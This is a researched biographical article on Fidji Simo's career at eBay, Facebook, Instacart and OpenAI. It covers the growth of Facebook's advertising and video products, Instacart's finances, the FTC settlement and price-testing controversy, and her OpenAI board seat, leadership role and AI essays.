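# Fidji Simo's career at Facebook, Instacart and OpenAI

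## From HEC Paris to head of the Facebook app, 2004 to 2021

Fidji Simo is a French-American technology executive who ran the Facebook app, then the grocery-delivery company Instacart, then the products and business of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Since July 2026 she has advised OpenAI part-time, having given up her full-time post there, CEO of AGI Deployment, after a long medical leave, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work that people do.)

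### School and eBay

Simo grew up in a family of fishermen in Sète, a port in the south of France, and was the first of them to finish high school, according to *Fidji Simo Is the New Face of Facebook* (Field, 2019). She studied at HEC Paris, a leading French business school, from 2004 to 2008, and has said that a scholarship made it possible (Euronews, 2025). She received the Master in Management of the school's Grande École programme in 2008 (HEC Paris, 2025). She spent the last year of the degree at UCLA's Anderson School of Management in Los Angeles, according to her speaker biography for the Online News Association's 2016 conference.

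The dates of Simo's master's degree (2008) and move to Facebook (2011) are firm, but sources disagree on when she started at eBay, the online marketplace. Field says she spent four years there before joining Facebook, which implies a 2007 start. Stackforce's *Fidji Simo*, a web profile that appears to be a copy of her own CV, gives January 2007. Smith (2025), in *Instacart boss Fidji Simo was the first member of her family*, also counts four years but places them after the master's degree, which would run past her move to Facebook. Euronews says she did an internship at eBay in the United States as part of the HEC programme, then persuaded the company to give her a job. She may have started as a student in 2007 and become permanent after graduating, which would reconcile most of these accounts, but this is a guess.

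Simo began in eBay's strategy group, where she advised senior executives on brand positioning, marketing and advertising, and rotated through the offices in France, Spain and the United States. According to the Stackforce profile, she led the launch of eBay Anuncios, a Spanish classified-advertising site, in 2009. She then joined a team that eBay had set up to start new businesses, where she worked on local commerce, which connects online shoppers with nearby shops.

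### Advertising in the News Feed

Facebook hired Simo into product marketing, and for two years she led the advertising programme for the News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that a user sees first. Until 2012, Facebook's advertisements appeared in places such as the right-hand column of its web page. That year, the company began putting them among the posts in the feed.

*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2013), part of Facebook's annual report for 2012, described much of how Facebook sold ads. Advertisers first chose whom to reach by age, location, gender or interests, using what people had told Facebook about themselves. The ads then went into an auction, where Facebook accepted no bid below a minimum called the market reserve price. Advertisers paid either for impressions (displays of the ad to a user) or for clicks.

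Facebook earns money from an ad sold by the click only when somebody clicks, so a lower bid can be worth more than a higher one. Suppose one advertiser offers $1 a click for an ad that one viewer in a hundred will click, and another offers 50 cents for an ad that three in a hundred will click. A thousand displays would bring in $10 for the first ad and $15 for the second. Facebook therefore benefits from predicting which ad each user will respond to, and it listed choosing more relevant ads as one way it planned to make its advertising more valuable.

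Facebook charges advertisers when an ad is displayed or clicked. If an advertiser has bought impressions and the same ad appears several times in one user's feed in a day, only the first display counts. The floor price also affects what Facebook earns. When the company lowered it in the last quarter of 2012, it delivered more ads at a lower average price, mostly in Asia and other markets where ads were already cheap.

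Phones made all this urgent. A phone screen has no room for a right-hand column, and Facebook sold no mobile advertising before 2012. Its monthly mobile users rose 57% that year, to 680 million, and 157 million of them did not use Facebook on a computer in December. Facebook (2013) announced that daily users on mobile devices outnumbered those on the web for the first time in the last quarter of the year. When users moved from computers to phones, they left behind most of the ad space Facebook had to sell. An ad in the feed could follow them, and it sold for a much higher price than one in the column because it was harder to miss. Facebook still showed fewer ads to each mobile user, so the higher price made up only part of the difference.

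Facebook's first mobile ad format, Sponsored Stories, appeared in early 2012, according to Digital Commerce 360, and mobile ad revenue doubled from $152 million in the third quarter to $306 million in the fourth. Griffith reported in *Facebook triumphant with mobile, less so with teens* (2014) that mobile advertising brought in $1.25 billion in the last quarter of 2013, about 53% of Facebook's advertising revenue and its first time above half. The table compares 2012 with 2018, the last full year before Simo took over the app.

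| | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $5.09 billion | $55.84 billion |
| Advertising revenue | $4.28 billion | $55.01 billion |
| Mobile share of advertising revenue | about 11% | 91% to 93%, depending on the quarter |
| Mobile advertising revenue (share × advertising revenue) | about $0.47 billion | a little over $50 billion |

The 2012 figures come from that year's annual report. The 2018 advertising revenue and mobile shares come from Facebook (2019) and the company's quarterly results. Facebook repeated the 2018 total in its annual report for 2019. By these figures, mobile advertising revenue grew about a hundredfold between 2012 and 2018.

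It is harder to say how much of Facebook's advertising growth was due to Simo. Her team developed its mobile ads, its video advertising and formats such as the carousel, a row of pictures that users swipe through, according to Digiday's *Fidji Simo, now in charge of Facebook's app*. The Online News Association's biography also credits her with cutting the number of ad formats from 27 to seven. But the business was already large, with $1.87 billion in advertising revenue in 2010, the year before she arrived. That revenue rose 36% in 2012, mainly because Facebook delivered 32% more ads, which it attributed chiefly to having more users. The 2018 total also includes Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012 and Simo did not run.

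Some profiles credit her with more. In Axios' *OpenAI names Instacart's Fidji Simo to run business side*, Sara Fischer called her the "product guru" behind both the app and its advertising platform. Field wrote that Simo had made video advertising the source of the vast majority of the $55 billion. Facebook published no figure that could support this, because it did not break down its advertising revenue by type of ad, as MarTech noted in *Facebook ad revenue tops $16.6 billion, driven by Instagram, Stories*.

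### Autoplay, Live and Watch

In 2014 Simo moved from marketing products to building them, as a director of product development. Two years later she led the product teams for video, news and influencers, as well as for advertising in the feed. During this period, complications from endometriosis kept her in bed for the last five months of a pregnancy, and she managed her team by video call. She told Field that she had feared losing credibility, but that admitting she was having a hard time had brought her closer to her team.

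Simo's teams developed autoplay, which automatically starts a video in the feed when the user scrolls to it. According to *We Discussed Facebook Live with the Executive Who Runs It* (Rao, 2016), by March 2016 500 million people were watching 100 million hours of video a day on Facebook, which works out to about 12 minutes per person.

Autoplay also makes it harder to define what counts as watching. In September 2016 Facebook disclosed that it had been overstating the average time people spent on a video. It had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, instead of by everyone for whom the video started. If a video plays for ten people, and six scroll on after one second while four stay for 20, the total is 86 seconds and the true average is 8.6, but Facebook's method gives 21.5. The company said that it had corrected the statistic and that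 the error had not affected what it charged. This only partly addressed the concerns of publishers and advertisers who were deciding how much to spend on video. Simo's teams built the video products, but that alone does not show that they were responsible for the faulty statistic.

Facebook Live lets users broadcast from their phones to anyone on Facebook at the time. Simo told Rao that the idea came from celebrities who were already trying to hold question-and-answer sessions with their followers. Facebook opened Live to public figures in August 2015, then to media companies, then more widely. *Fortune*, which published the interview, first credited Simo with creating Live, then printed a correction saying that it was created by a team that later came to report to her. Her documented role came after that. She showed early sketches to publishers in confidence and asked what they thought,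 and once Live began to catch on, she increased its engineering team from 10 people to 100 within a week, Digiday reported.

Simo had evidence for the bet. She told Rao that people spent three times as long on a video when it was live, and that celebrities received many more comments. This didn't show that many people would keep broadcasting or that publishers could make a living from it. By 2019, Digiday had called Live a "dud".

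Early in 2017 Facebook made Simo vice president of video, games and monetisation, with more than 700 product managers and engineers under her. During this period the company introduced Facebook Watch, a section of the app for shows. It first planned Watch for professionally made programmes, then kept changing the plan to try to get people to use it. A former Facebook product executive told Digiday that staff had to keep going back to publishers with new priorities: "You end up not giving people enough time to adapt to changes." Media companies also lost interest in Instant Articles, another product of Simo's team.

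Publishers did not hold this against her personally. Those who spoke to Digiday called her accessible and said she brought them in early. But she had argued in an interview with the investment firm First Round Capital that a company can shift people quickly only if its culture treats change as normal. Facebook's engineers could adapt to such changes more easily than a publisher that had hired staff to make shows for Watch.

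### Head of the app, March 2019 to July 2021

Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, left in March 2019, and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, divided Cox's responsibilities among four executives. Simo took over the Facebook app, which had nearly 2.4 billion users. Her organisation grew to more than 4,000 product managers and engineers.

The same week, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killing on Facebook Live. Simo had been in charge of video for the previous two years. "It's heartbreaking to see bad actors misusing the product," she told Field. Facebook responded by restricting access to Live for people who had already broken its rules, which does not stop someone whose first offence is the broadcast itself.

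Simo defended Live by saying that the vast majority of its uses are good. She mentioned her daughter talking to a grandmother in France, and people in the Indian state of Kerala whom rescuers found because they had gone live from a flood. Field added the case of Philando Castile, whom a Minnesota police officer shot in 2016. His girlfriend streamed the aftermath, and the case drew national attention. A delay or a review before each broadcast would have prevented some of these benefits. But the share of good uses does not show how much harm the rare bad one may do, or what safeguards Facebook should have built before it opened Live to everyone. In 2025 Simo judged that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to anticipate its products' risks.

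She took over while Facebook was trying to recover from several scandals. The research firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested users' data, a security breach had put tens of millions of accounts at risk, and moderators were complaining about their working conditions. Zuckerberg had announced a shift from the public "town square" towards private communication among friends and family. Simo contributed a 2019 redesign of the app that gave more room to Groups and, in her words to Bustle, "put communities at the centre of the experience". She also worked on a dating service and a fundraising tool for groups.

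She called the safety of people and their information her "number-one priority". As evidence of progress, she told Field that Facebook had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, most within minutes of their creation. That number is nearly as large as the app's whole membership, but it does not show how many fake accounts Facebook missed.

Men made up 63% of Facebook's workforce in 2019, and most of its senior product and engineering executives. Simo co-founded Women in Product, a nonprofit that works to advance women's careers in technology and argues for equal representation at work, according to the Women Business Collaborative. Her departure in July 2021 to become chief executive of Instacart left Facebook with even fewer senior women, as Hinchliffe observed in *Fidji Simo tapped as CEO of Instacart* (2021). Her deputy, Tom Alison, who had run the app during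 her absences, took over a service with more than 1.88 billion daily users, according to BloombergQuint's *Facebook Appoints New Main App Boss After Instacart Poaches Simo*.

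## Chief executive of Instacart, 2021 to 2025

Simo joined Instacart's board in January 2021. That August she replaced the company's founder, Apoorva Mehta, as chief executive, and Mehta became executive chairman. Instacart delivers groceries from shops it does not own. Demand surged in the pandemic, with orders rising 245% in 2020. Investors valued the company at $39 billion in 2021, but it lost $73 million that year. Order growth slowed to 30% in 2021, 18% in 2022 and almost zero in the first half of 2023.

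### Four parties to an order

A customer chooses groceries from a nearby supermarket in Instacart's app. A shopper, usually a contractor, accepts the job, collects the groceries and delivers them to the customer's home. The supermarket makes the sale and pays Instacart a fee, usually a percentage of the order. The customer pays a delivery fee and a service fee, and can tip the shopper. Brands such as Pepsi and Nestlé also pay Instacart to promote their products to people who are already buying food.

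Instacart's average order in 2022 came to $110, including taxes, fees and tips, according to the prospectus for its initial public offering. The supermarket and the customer together paid about $16 in fees. Roughly $9 of that went to the shopper and a small amount to discounts and refunds, which left Instacart about $7. Advertising added $3. Card processing, hosting, insurance and similar costs came to $3, so the gross profit was about $7.

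Advertising and a small amount of other income brought in $740 million in 2022, or 29% of Instacart's $2,551 million revenue. Advertising's share of gross profit was larger because ads don't require drivers. If all of the direct costs belong to deliveries, as most of them do, advertising supplied about 40% of the $1,831 million gross profit. Net income was $428 million, but $358 million of that was a one-off tax benefit, leaving $70 million. Without advertising, Instacart would have lost money unless the salespeople and engineers needed to sell ads had used up about nine-tenths of the advertising revenue.

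### Ads, software and carts

Retail media is advertising that a shop or delivery service sells next to the goods. Simo had spent years on a similar business in Facebook's feed. Instacart charges for sponsored products by the click, and for banners either each time they are shown or at a fixed price. It can also tell a brand whether a person who saw an ad then bought the product, which is hard to establish for a television ad.

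Instacart's advertising business predated Simo, however. Its revenue grew 340% in 2020 and 94% in 2021, which implies about $67 million in 2019 and $572 million in 2021, the year she took over. Under Simo, advertising grew about as fast as the company as a whole. Advertising revenue rose another 29% in 2022, but its share of total revenue slipped from 31% to 29% because income from fees grew faster. Feng, Mc Gowen and Chen (2025), in *Long*, a student investment pitch, put the share at about 30% in late 2025.

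The second part of her strategy was to sell technology to grocers. In a letter at the front of the prospectus, she argued that a neighbourhood grocer could not match the technology of its largest online competitors, and that Instacart could supply it. In March 2022 the company combined its tools for retailers into one package, which they could use to run their own websites, send out Instacart's shoppers, or earn money by showing Instacart's ads on their own pages. By mid-2023 Instacart powered online shops for more than 550 chains, and these services accounted for about a fifth of the value of all orders.

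Simo also wanted a share of the shopping people still do in person, which was about 90% of the total. In October 2021 Instacart paid $350 million for Caper, a maker of smart carts. Customers bag their goods as they go, see their shopping list on a screen and pay at the cart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) noted that the screen can also show ads and offers based on where the customer is standing and what they have bought before. The cart therefore extends Instacart's advertising business to people who never order online.

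In March 2023, Instacart was among the first companies with a plugin for ChatGPT, which let users ask for a recipe and add the ingredients to an Instacart basket. Two months later it introduced Ask Instacart, which let customers type questions into its own search box, such as what to cook for a child who cannot eat dairy. The feature combined OpenAI's technology with Instacart's own models and product data.

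Only Instacart's older, less visible AI had a clear effect on profit. Before Simo arrived, the company had begun using machine learning to suggest replacements for out-of-stock items, which reduced refunds, and to combine several orders into one trip. Between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2023, the average number of orders per trip rose by 50%, and the cost of fulfilling orders fell from 10.2% of their value to 7.1%.

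### The IPO

In September 2023, Instacart and its existing investors sold 22 million shares at $30 each, raising $660 million. The investors sold 7.9 million of those shares, so the company received about $400 million after fees. PepsiCo agreed to buy $175 million of Instacart's preferred stock at the same time.

Instacart could spend little of this money on expansion. Employees held shares that would become fully theirs only when the company listed, and Instacart expected to pay about $569 million in taxes on their behalf, mainly from the money it had just raised. The listing served chiefly to let employees and early investors sell their shares.

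The IPO was also a test for other technology companies waiting to list. Gould and Lung (2023), in *Instacart’s IPO shows the market for new public listings is thawing*, described investors as still anxious, even after the chip designer Arm's successful debut the week before. Trading began on 19 September, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, which also lists a later investor lawsuit over the offering. The shares opened at $42 and closed at $33.70, 12% above the offer price. Within weeks they were trading below $30.

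The offer price valued Instacart at about $10 billion, roughly a quarter of its private peak. The value the company assigned to the stock it granted employees had already fallen, from an average of $120 a share in 2021 to under $36 in the first half of 2023. Much of the drop came from the end of the pandemic boom and from higher interest rates, which lowered the valuations of technology companies generally, so it is a poor measure of Simo's two years in charge. Mehta left when the company listed, and Simo took over as chair of the board.

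### Growth from a bigger share of each order

Revenue continued to rise after the IPO, to $3.04 billion in 2023 and $3.38 billion in 2024. The company lost $1.62 billion in 2023, mostly because accounting rules required it to record the cost of those employee shares when it listed. In 2024 it earned a profit of $457 million.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 223 million | 263 million | 294 million |
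| Value of orders | $24.9 billion | $28.8 billion | $33.5 billion |
| Revenue | $1.83 billion | $2.55 billion | $3.38 billion |
| Revenue as a share of order value | 7.4% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Net income | –$73 million | $428 million | $457 million |

The value of orders rose by about a third between 2021 and 2024, while revenue rose by 84%. If Instacart had kept the same share of each order in 2024 as in 2021, 7.4%, its revenue would have been about $2.5 billion, $0.9 billion lower than it was. Some of the increase came from advertising. Fees to customers and retailers also rose, from 14.2% of order value in 2021 to 14.9% in 2022. Instacart subtracts shoppers' pay before it reports revenue, so lower delivery costs also increase its reported revenue. Simo made the company profitable largely by increasing what it earned on each order, and several of the complaints against it concern how it did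 so.

Feng and colleagues reported a share price of $40.20, about a third above the offer price, on 21 November 2025, three months after Simo left. In October 2026 the delivery company DoorDash announced that it would buy Instacart for $65 a share, more than double the offer price. The total of about $17 billion was less than half the 2021 valuation.

### Shoppers' pay and the 2024 layoffs

Instacart had about 600,000 active shoppers in mid-2023. It pays them by the batch (one trip with one or more orders) and sets the amount by the number and weight of the items, the distance and the expected time. Disputes over shoppers' pay began before Simo's tenure. The company paid $4.6 million in 2017 to settle a suit by shoppers who argued that they were employees, and a new pay system angered many shoppers in 2018. In the summer of 2023, under Simo and with its IPO approaching, Instacart cut the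 minimum payment for a batch from $7 to $4.

Instacart replied that combining orders benefits both sides, and that shoppers' hourly earnings had risen significantly since 2019. Hourly earnings can rise even as pay per order falls. For example, if a shopper goes from earning $12 for a one-hour order to earning $18 for two orders that together take 80 minutes, the hourly rate rises to $13.50, while Instacart's cost per delivery falls to $9. But contractors pay for their own cars and fuel, and an hourly figure depends on whether it includes time spent waiting for work. A shopper offered a single small order at the new minimum also gains nothing from combined orders.

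In February 2024 Simo decided to cut about 250 jobs at Instacart, some 7% of its staff. She told shareholders that this would flatten the organisation and let it concentrate on its most promising products. The company had hired quickly in 2021, and its headcount had peaked in the second quarter of 2022. It had announced a much larger cut, of nearly 2,000 in-store workers, in January 2021, when Simo was joining the board but was not yet chief executive.

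### The Federal Trade Commission case

In December 2025 Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC accused Instacart of advertising free delivery that was not free, promising a "100% satisfaction guarantee" that often did not lead to a full refund, and enrolling people in paid memberships without their informed consent.

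Instacart's "free delivery" offer waived the delivery fee, but customers still paid a service fee that added at least 7.5% to 15% to the cost and did not apply to orders they collected themselves. They typically saw this fee only at checkout, after spending an average of 36 minutes on a first order, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025). Instacart had made a service fee mandatory in 2018, but in November 2021, three months after Simo took over, its researchers reported that some customers considered the offer a "bait-and-switch". Internal reports in 2022 and 2023 described the same confusion.

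The refund practice began during her tenure. Until 2022, a customer who reported a missing or damaged item in the app could choose between a refund and credit towards another order. That year Instacart ran an experiment named "hide_refund", which removed the refund option from the app, so customers had to contact support to get their money back. More people accepted credit, and fewer reported problems. In July 2022 the company estimated that the change would save $289,000 a week, about $15 million a year, and it made the change permanent.

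The membership, Instacart+, usually costs $99 a year, and most members joined through a free trial that renewed automatically. The FTC counted more than 30 million trials between December 2020 and September 2024, a period that began before Simo became chief executive and covered most of her time in the job. The agency alleged that in most cases the only notice of the coming charge was in small print below the sign-up button.

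Instacart told Insurance Journal (2025), "We flatly deny any allegations of wrongdoing by the agency." In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order requires the company to disclose other fees wherever it advertises free delivery and to tell customers about every remedy available to them. No court ruled on the evidence, and the FTC sued only the company, so the case did not establish what Simo knew or approved. Still, the quotations from internal research are hard to dismiss because they show staff describing the problem years before the agency sued.

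### Different prices for the same eggs

That month Instacart also stopped testing prices on its customers. The tests used technology from Eversight, a company it bought in September 2022. The technology shows people different prices for the same item at random and compares how many buy it at each price. The results are used to advise the retailer, which sets the price. Instacart advertised that this could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%. It also told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

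In September 2025 Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to test Instacart's prices. They asked 437 volunteers to add the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time, at five Safeway and Target stores, and to send screenshots. After discarding incomplete entries, they had 193 sets of prices. About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost from $3.99 to $4.79, and the widest gap on any item was 23%. The total price of a basket varied by about 7%.

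The group calculated that this could make a difference of about $1,200 a year to a family of four. The estimate assumes that one family always gets the high prices and another always gets the low ones. If the company assigns prices at random each time, most of the difference would average out over a year. The 74% figure covers only a short shopping list at five stores, although a smaller test in November found similar variation at four other chains.

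Instacart said in its defence that it did not use personal data or raise prices when demand was high, Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported. The study found that age, income, sex, race and past use of Instacart did not explain who saw which price, which fits that account. But even if prices were random, the variation was hidden from customers, and the company conceded that the tests had left them doubting what they saw. It ended the tests on 22 December, four days after Canadian Grocer's *Instacart settles with FTC over deceptive practices but faces separate investigation* (2025) reported that the company was also under investigation over its prices.

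The volunteers did their shopping a month after Simo had left, but the programme began under her leadership, when Instacart bought Eversight and, in 2023, started offering the tests to retailers. On an earnings call in November 2024, Simo promoted the technology as a way to learn "which categories of products our customers [are] more price sensitive on".

### Other posts and the handover

Simo co-founded the Metrodora Institute, a clinic and research centre for disorders that involve both the nervous and immune systems, in October 2021. Her own diagnosis with one such illness had taken years, and Smith reported that she told an audience in 2024 the level of research was "absolutely appalling". The institute opened in Salt Lake City in April 2023 and ended its clinical work on 16 July 2025. Its research foundation continued under another name, and Simo co-founded a separate company, ChronicleBio,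 to collect data on the same diseases. She also joined the board of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, in December 2021.

Simo had expected to stay at Instacart for several more years, according to Global Finance's *Open AI*, but announced in May 2025 that she would leave for OpenAI. She helped choose her successor, chief business officer Chris Rogers, who took over on 15 August. She said she would remain chair of the board through the move. It is unclear whether or when she gave up that post. In late 2026, one public profile of Instacart still listed her as chair, while a profile of Simo listed Shopify as her only current board seat.

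## From OpenAI's board to CEO of Applications, March 2024 to September 2025

Simo first worked with OpenAI as a director, while she was still running Instacart. On 8 March 2024 she joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Four months earlier, the board's previous members had fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who returned within days.

### A board rebuilt after a firing

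The old board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and removed him and his co-founder Greg Brockman as directors. Microsoft, which had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI, and other investors supported Altman, and many employees threatened to leave, as Kahn recalled in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* (2025). On 21 November OpenAI decided to rehire both men.

In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that the old board fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not oblige them to. They also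 found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or any warning to the people most affected, and had not foreseen that the firing would destabilise the company.

OpenAI released these findings together with the names of three new directors: Simo; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had run the Gates Foundation; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. They joined a three-member board (chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Larry Summers) that OpenAI had promised to enlarge. Altman also got his seat back, bringing the board to seven. OpenAI (2024) said that the three new directors had all led global organisations and dealt with complex regulation. It introduced Simo as a "consumer technology industry veteran" and listed the Facebook products she had overseen.

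None of the three was an AI researcher. In August OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who researches AI safety, to the board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. OpenAI (2024) listed the committee's other members as Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman, Paul Nakasone and technical experts from the company. Simo was not on it. The board had created several other committees in March, including one for mission and strategy, but OpenAI did not say who would sit on them, so it is unclear whether Simo joined any.

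She probably left the board between May and August 2025, though the exact date is also unclear. She was still a director when OpenAI announced her new job in May, and her Wikipedia biography, as of March 2026, places her time on the board before her employment. After helping to supervise Altman as a director, she reported to him as an executive.

### What Simo took over and what Altman kept

In a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published on 7 May, Altman announced that Simo would become CEO of Applications, in charge of the business and operational teams "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". A leak had led him to announce the appointment earlier than planned. He wrote that the research lab had also become a product company with hundreds of millions of users and a builder of computing infrastructure, and that each of these could be a large company of its own.

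Altman did not say which executives would report to her. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Bloomberg source who named chief product officer Kevin Weil, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap. Simo's biography for the Cannes Lions advertising festival later listed her responsibilities as product development, engineering, sales, finance, marketing, legal and people teams. These cover most of what an ordinary technology company does, and Altman called them OpenAI's "traditional" functions.

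Altman remained chief executive of the whole company and said he would stay closely involved in key decisions. He continued to directly oversee Research, which develops the models; Compute, which obtains the data centres and chips to run them; and Safety Systems, which works to make the models safe to use. He planned to spend more time on all three.

Simo therefore had no direct authority over the main group responsible for safety. If her product managers wanted to release a feature next week and Safety Systems wanted another month of tests, neither could give the other orders, and a dispute they could not settle would go to Altman. The advantage was that the executive responsible for revenue could not cut the safety group's budget or tell it to hurry. But this left Altman alone to weigh the two sides, and he had his own reasons to want growth. Product teams also still made some safety decisions,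 such as what ChatGPT remembered about its users and what controls parents got. Simo's later work on mental health involved decisions of this kind.

Outside observers paid more attention to advertising. Axios saw the hire as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to compete with Google and Meta, the largest sellers of online ads. OpenAI had promised investors rapid revenue growth, but it earned its money from subscriptions and business customers and had sold no advertising. Altman's message did not mention advertising. The prediction was a reasonable guess based on OpenAI's need for money and Simo's record at Facebook and Instacart.

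Kahn wrote that the appointment might raise questions about Altman's focus, and even about how long he would stay. Investors such as Thrive Capital's Josh Kushner had backed OpenAI largely because they believed in Altman. The Information, which broke the news, had cited unnamed sources saying that Altman did not want to run all of OpenAI for much longer. Simo told Instacart's staff that she was making the move because she had a passion for AI, particularly for its potential to cure diseases. Kahn pointed out that OpenAI, unlike Google DeepMind, had no programme at the time to build tools specifically for biological or medical research.

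### The empowerment essay

A few weeks before she started, Simo (2025) described her hopes for AI in *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all*. She argued that every major technology can spread or concentrate power, by which she meant the ability to make better decisions, shape the world and control one's own life. Left alone, new technology tends to favour people who already have money, credentials and connections, so the result depends on how companies build and share it. Rich people have always been able to pay for tutors, coaches, assistants and second opinions. If AI can provide similar help that is affordable, easy to understand and available everywhere, many more people will have the advantages that used to require wealth.

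She applied this to six areas:

- **Knowledge:** AI can explain a subject in plain language, at the learner's own pace.
- **Health:** It can explain laboratory results and medical jargon. When Simo became ill, she had to carry information between specialists who did not talk to each other, and she hired a tutor from Stanford to teach her biology and genetics.
- **Creative expression:** People who cannot draw or compose can still turn an idea into a picture or a song. Simo paints, and uses generated images to help her get what she imagines onto canvas.
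- **Economic freedom:** People can start a business without knowing how to code. Her nine-year-old daughter made a website for a party-planning service in a weekend.
- **Time:** The average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on housework and errands, and AI agents could take over some of the planning, much as Instacart had made a luxury ordinary.
- **Support:** AI could act as a coach for people who cannot afford one or do not want to confide in family and friends.

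The argument works better for some of these than for others. An explanation of a blood test is just as useful to a patient if everyone else has one too, but the value of a polished job application depends on its being better than the others. If AI gives every applicant a good letter, employers will choose on some other basis, perhaps the credentials and connections that Simo wanted to make less important. A website for a new business is somewhere in between, since it helps the owner reach customers, but competitors can use AI to make one too.

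Some of her evidence was also weak. She cited a 2024 Shopify report, which found that people running a business alone launched it 70% faster if they used AI tools. But those who chose to use the tools may already have been better with technology. Simo was on Shopify's board, which she did not mention in the essay.

She conceded that companies will hire fewer people because existing teams will get more done, and wrote that "some jobs will be eliminated entirely". She expected many new jobs to appear and called for training so that the gains would be widely shared. She did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or created, or how long people such as customer service workers might be out of work before the new jobs appeared, which could take years.

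Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Exec Has a Grand Plan to Make AI for Everyone* also raised this problem, citing unnamed critics who thought AI might destroy jobs faster than it creates them. Others had warned that companies which promise to democratise a technology often end up selling premium subscriptions and keeping control for themselves. Simo said in September that the vast majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, but she made no commitment about how good the free version would remain compared with the paid ones. She also did not discuss the power OpenAI would gain if hundreds of millions of people relied on it for teaching, medical explanations and emotional support.

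Simo's essay does not discuss the main dangers that AI safety researchers worry about, such as people using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, or humans losing control of very capable systems. Leaving out loss of control is understandable, because she was writing about consumer products and safety research belonged to Altman's side of the company. Leaving out misuse is harder to justify, because a tool that lets people write software without training can also help them write malicious software. She also did not mention the risk of AI giving a patient a wrong answer, or discuss privacy, although the coach she imagined would draw on a "full understanding of all aspects of your life".

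### Do people learn twice as much with an AI tutor?

Simo's most specific claim was that an AI tutor teaches people twice as much as a human tutor does, and that its advantage over an ordinary classroom is larger still. She did not name a study, but her claim resembles the result of a Harvard trial that Kestin and colleagues published in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. In that trial, physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a class in which they worked through problems with instructors. If this was her source, she changed the comparison from a class to a human tutor, who can give one student full attention. The trial also involved students at a highly selective university and a tutor that the course's own teachers had carefully prepared.

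She also cited an OpenAI study in which 90% of users said ChatGPT helped them understand complex ideas more easily. This measures how people felt about the explanation, and a student can find an explanation clear but still be unable to solve the next problem without help.

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had mixed results. In June, Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. It was more than those students typically gain in a year, so Simo's claim may have been too modest in this case.

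The other two were less encouraging. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, a site with free lessons and exercises, with an added AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor and made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy alone. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would take an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

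These results do not support a general rule that AI doubles learning. They suggest that much depends on whether students use the tutor, and whether they use it to practise or to avoid the work. A year after Simo's essay, OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) acknowledged that the company's analysis of homework conversations did not yet establish how often people were practising productively and how often they only wanted a quick answer.

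Simo predicted that AI tutors would close the gap between people who have the resources to learn and people who don't. In the Sierra Leone trial, the tutor helped students in a poor country, but the stronger students gained most. AI could therefore narrow the gap between countries while widening it within a classroom.

### Ten million certificates and a jobs platform

Simo returned to the subject of work soon after starting her new job. On 4 September 2025, she wrote in *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* (Simo, 2025) that OpenAI could not eliminate the disruption AI would cause, but could teach people to use AI and connect them with employers. She announced two projects as part of OpenAI's support for a White House campaign on AI literacy.

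The first, the OpenAI Jobs Platform, would use AI to match employers with workers who have AI skills. It would include a section for small businesses and local governments, which struggle to compete with large companies for these workers. OpenAI planned to launch it the following year, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Plans Jobs Platform, Certification Program for AI Roles* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), a spokesperson said it could be ready by mid-2026.

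The second project was a set of certificates for different levels of skill, from basic use of AI at work to prompt engineering, which means writing instructions that get good results from a model. Simo promised that anyone would be able to prepare for and earn a certificate without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI committed to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030, with partners including Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States. To reach that number by the end of 2029, it would have to certify more than 190,000 people a month from the day of the announcement.

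Simo admitted that retraining programmes have not always led to better jobs or higher pay. She thought OpenAI could do better because employers would help decide what to teach and the jobs platform would show which skills they wanted. The certificates and the platform therefore depended on each other, since a certificate does little for a worker if no employer looks for it, and employers have little reason to look until enough good candidates hold one.

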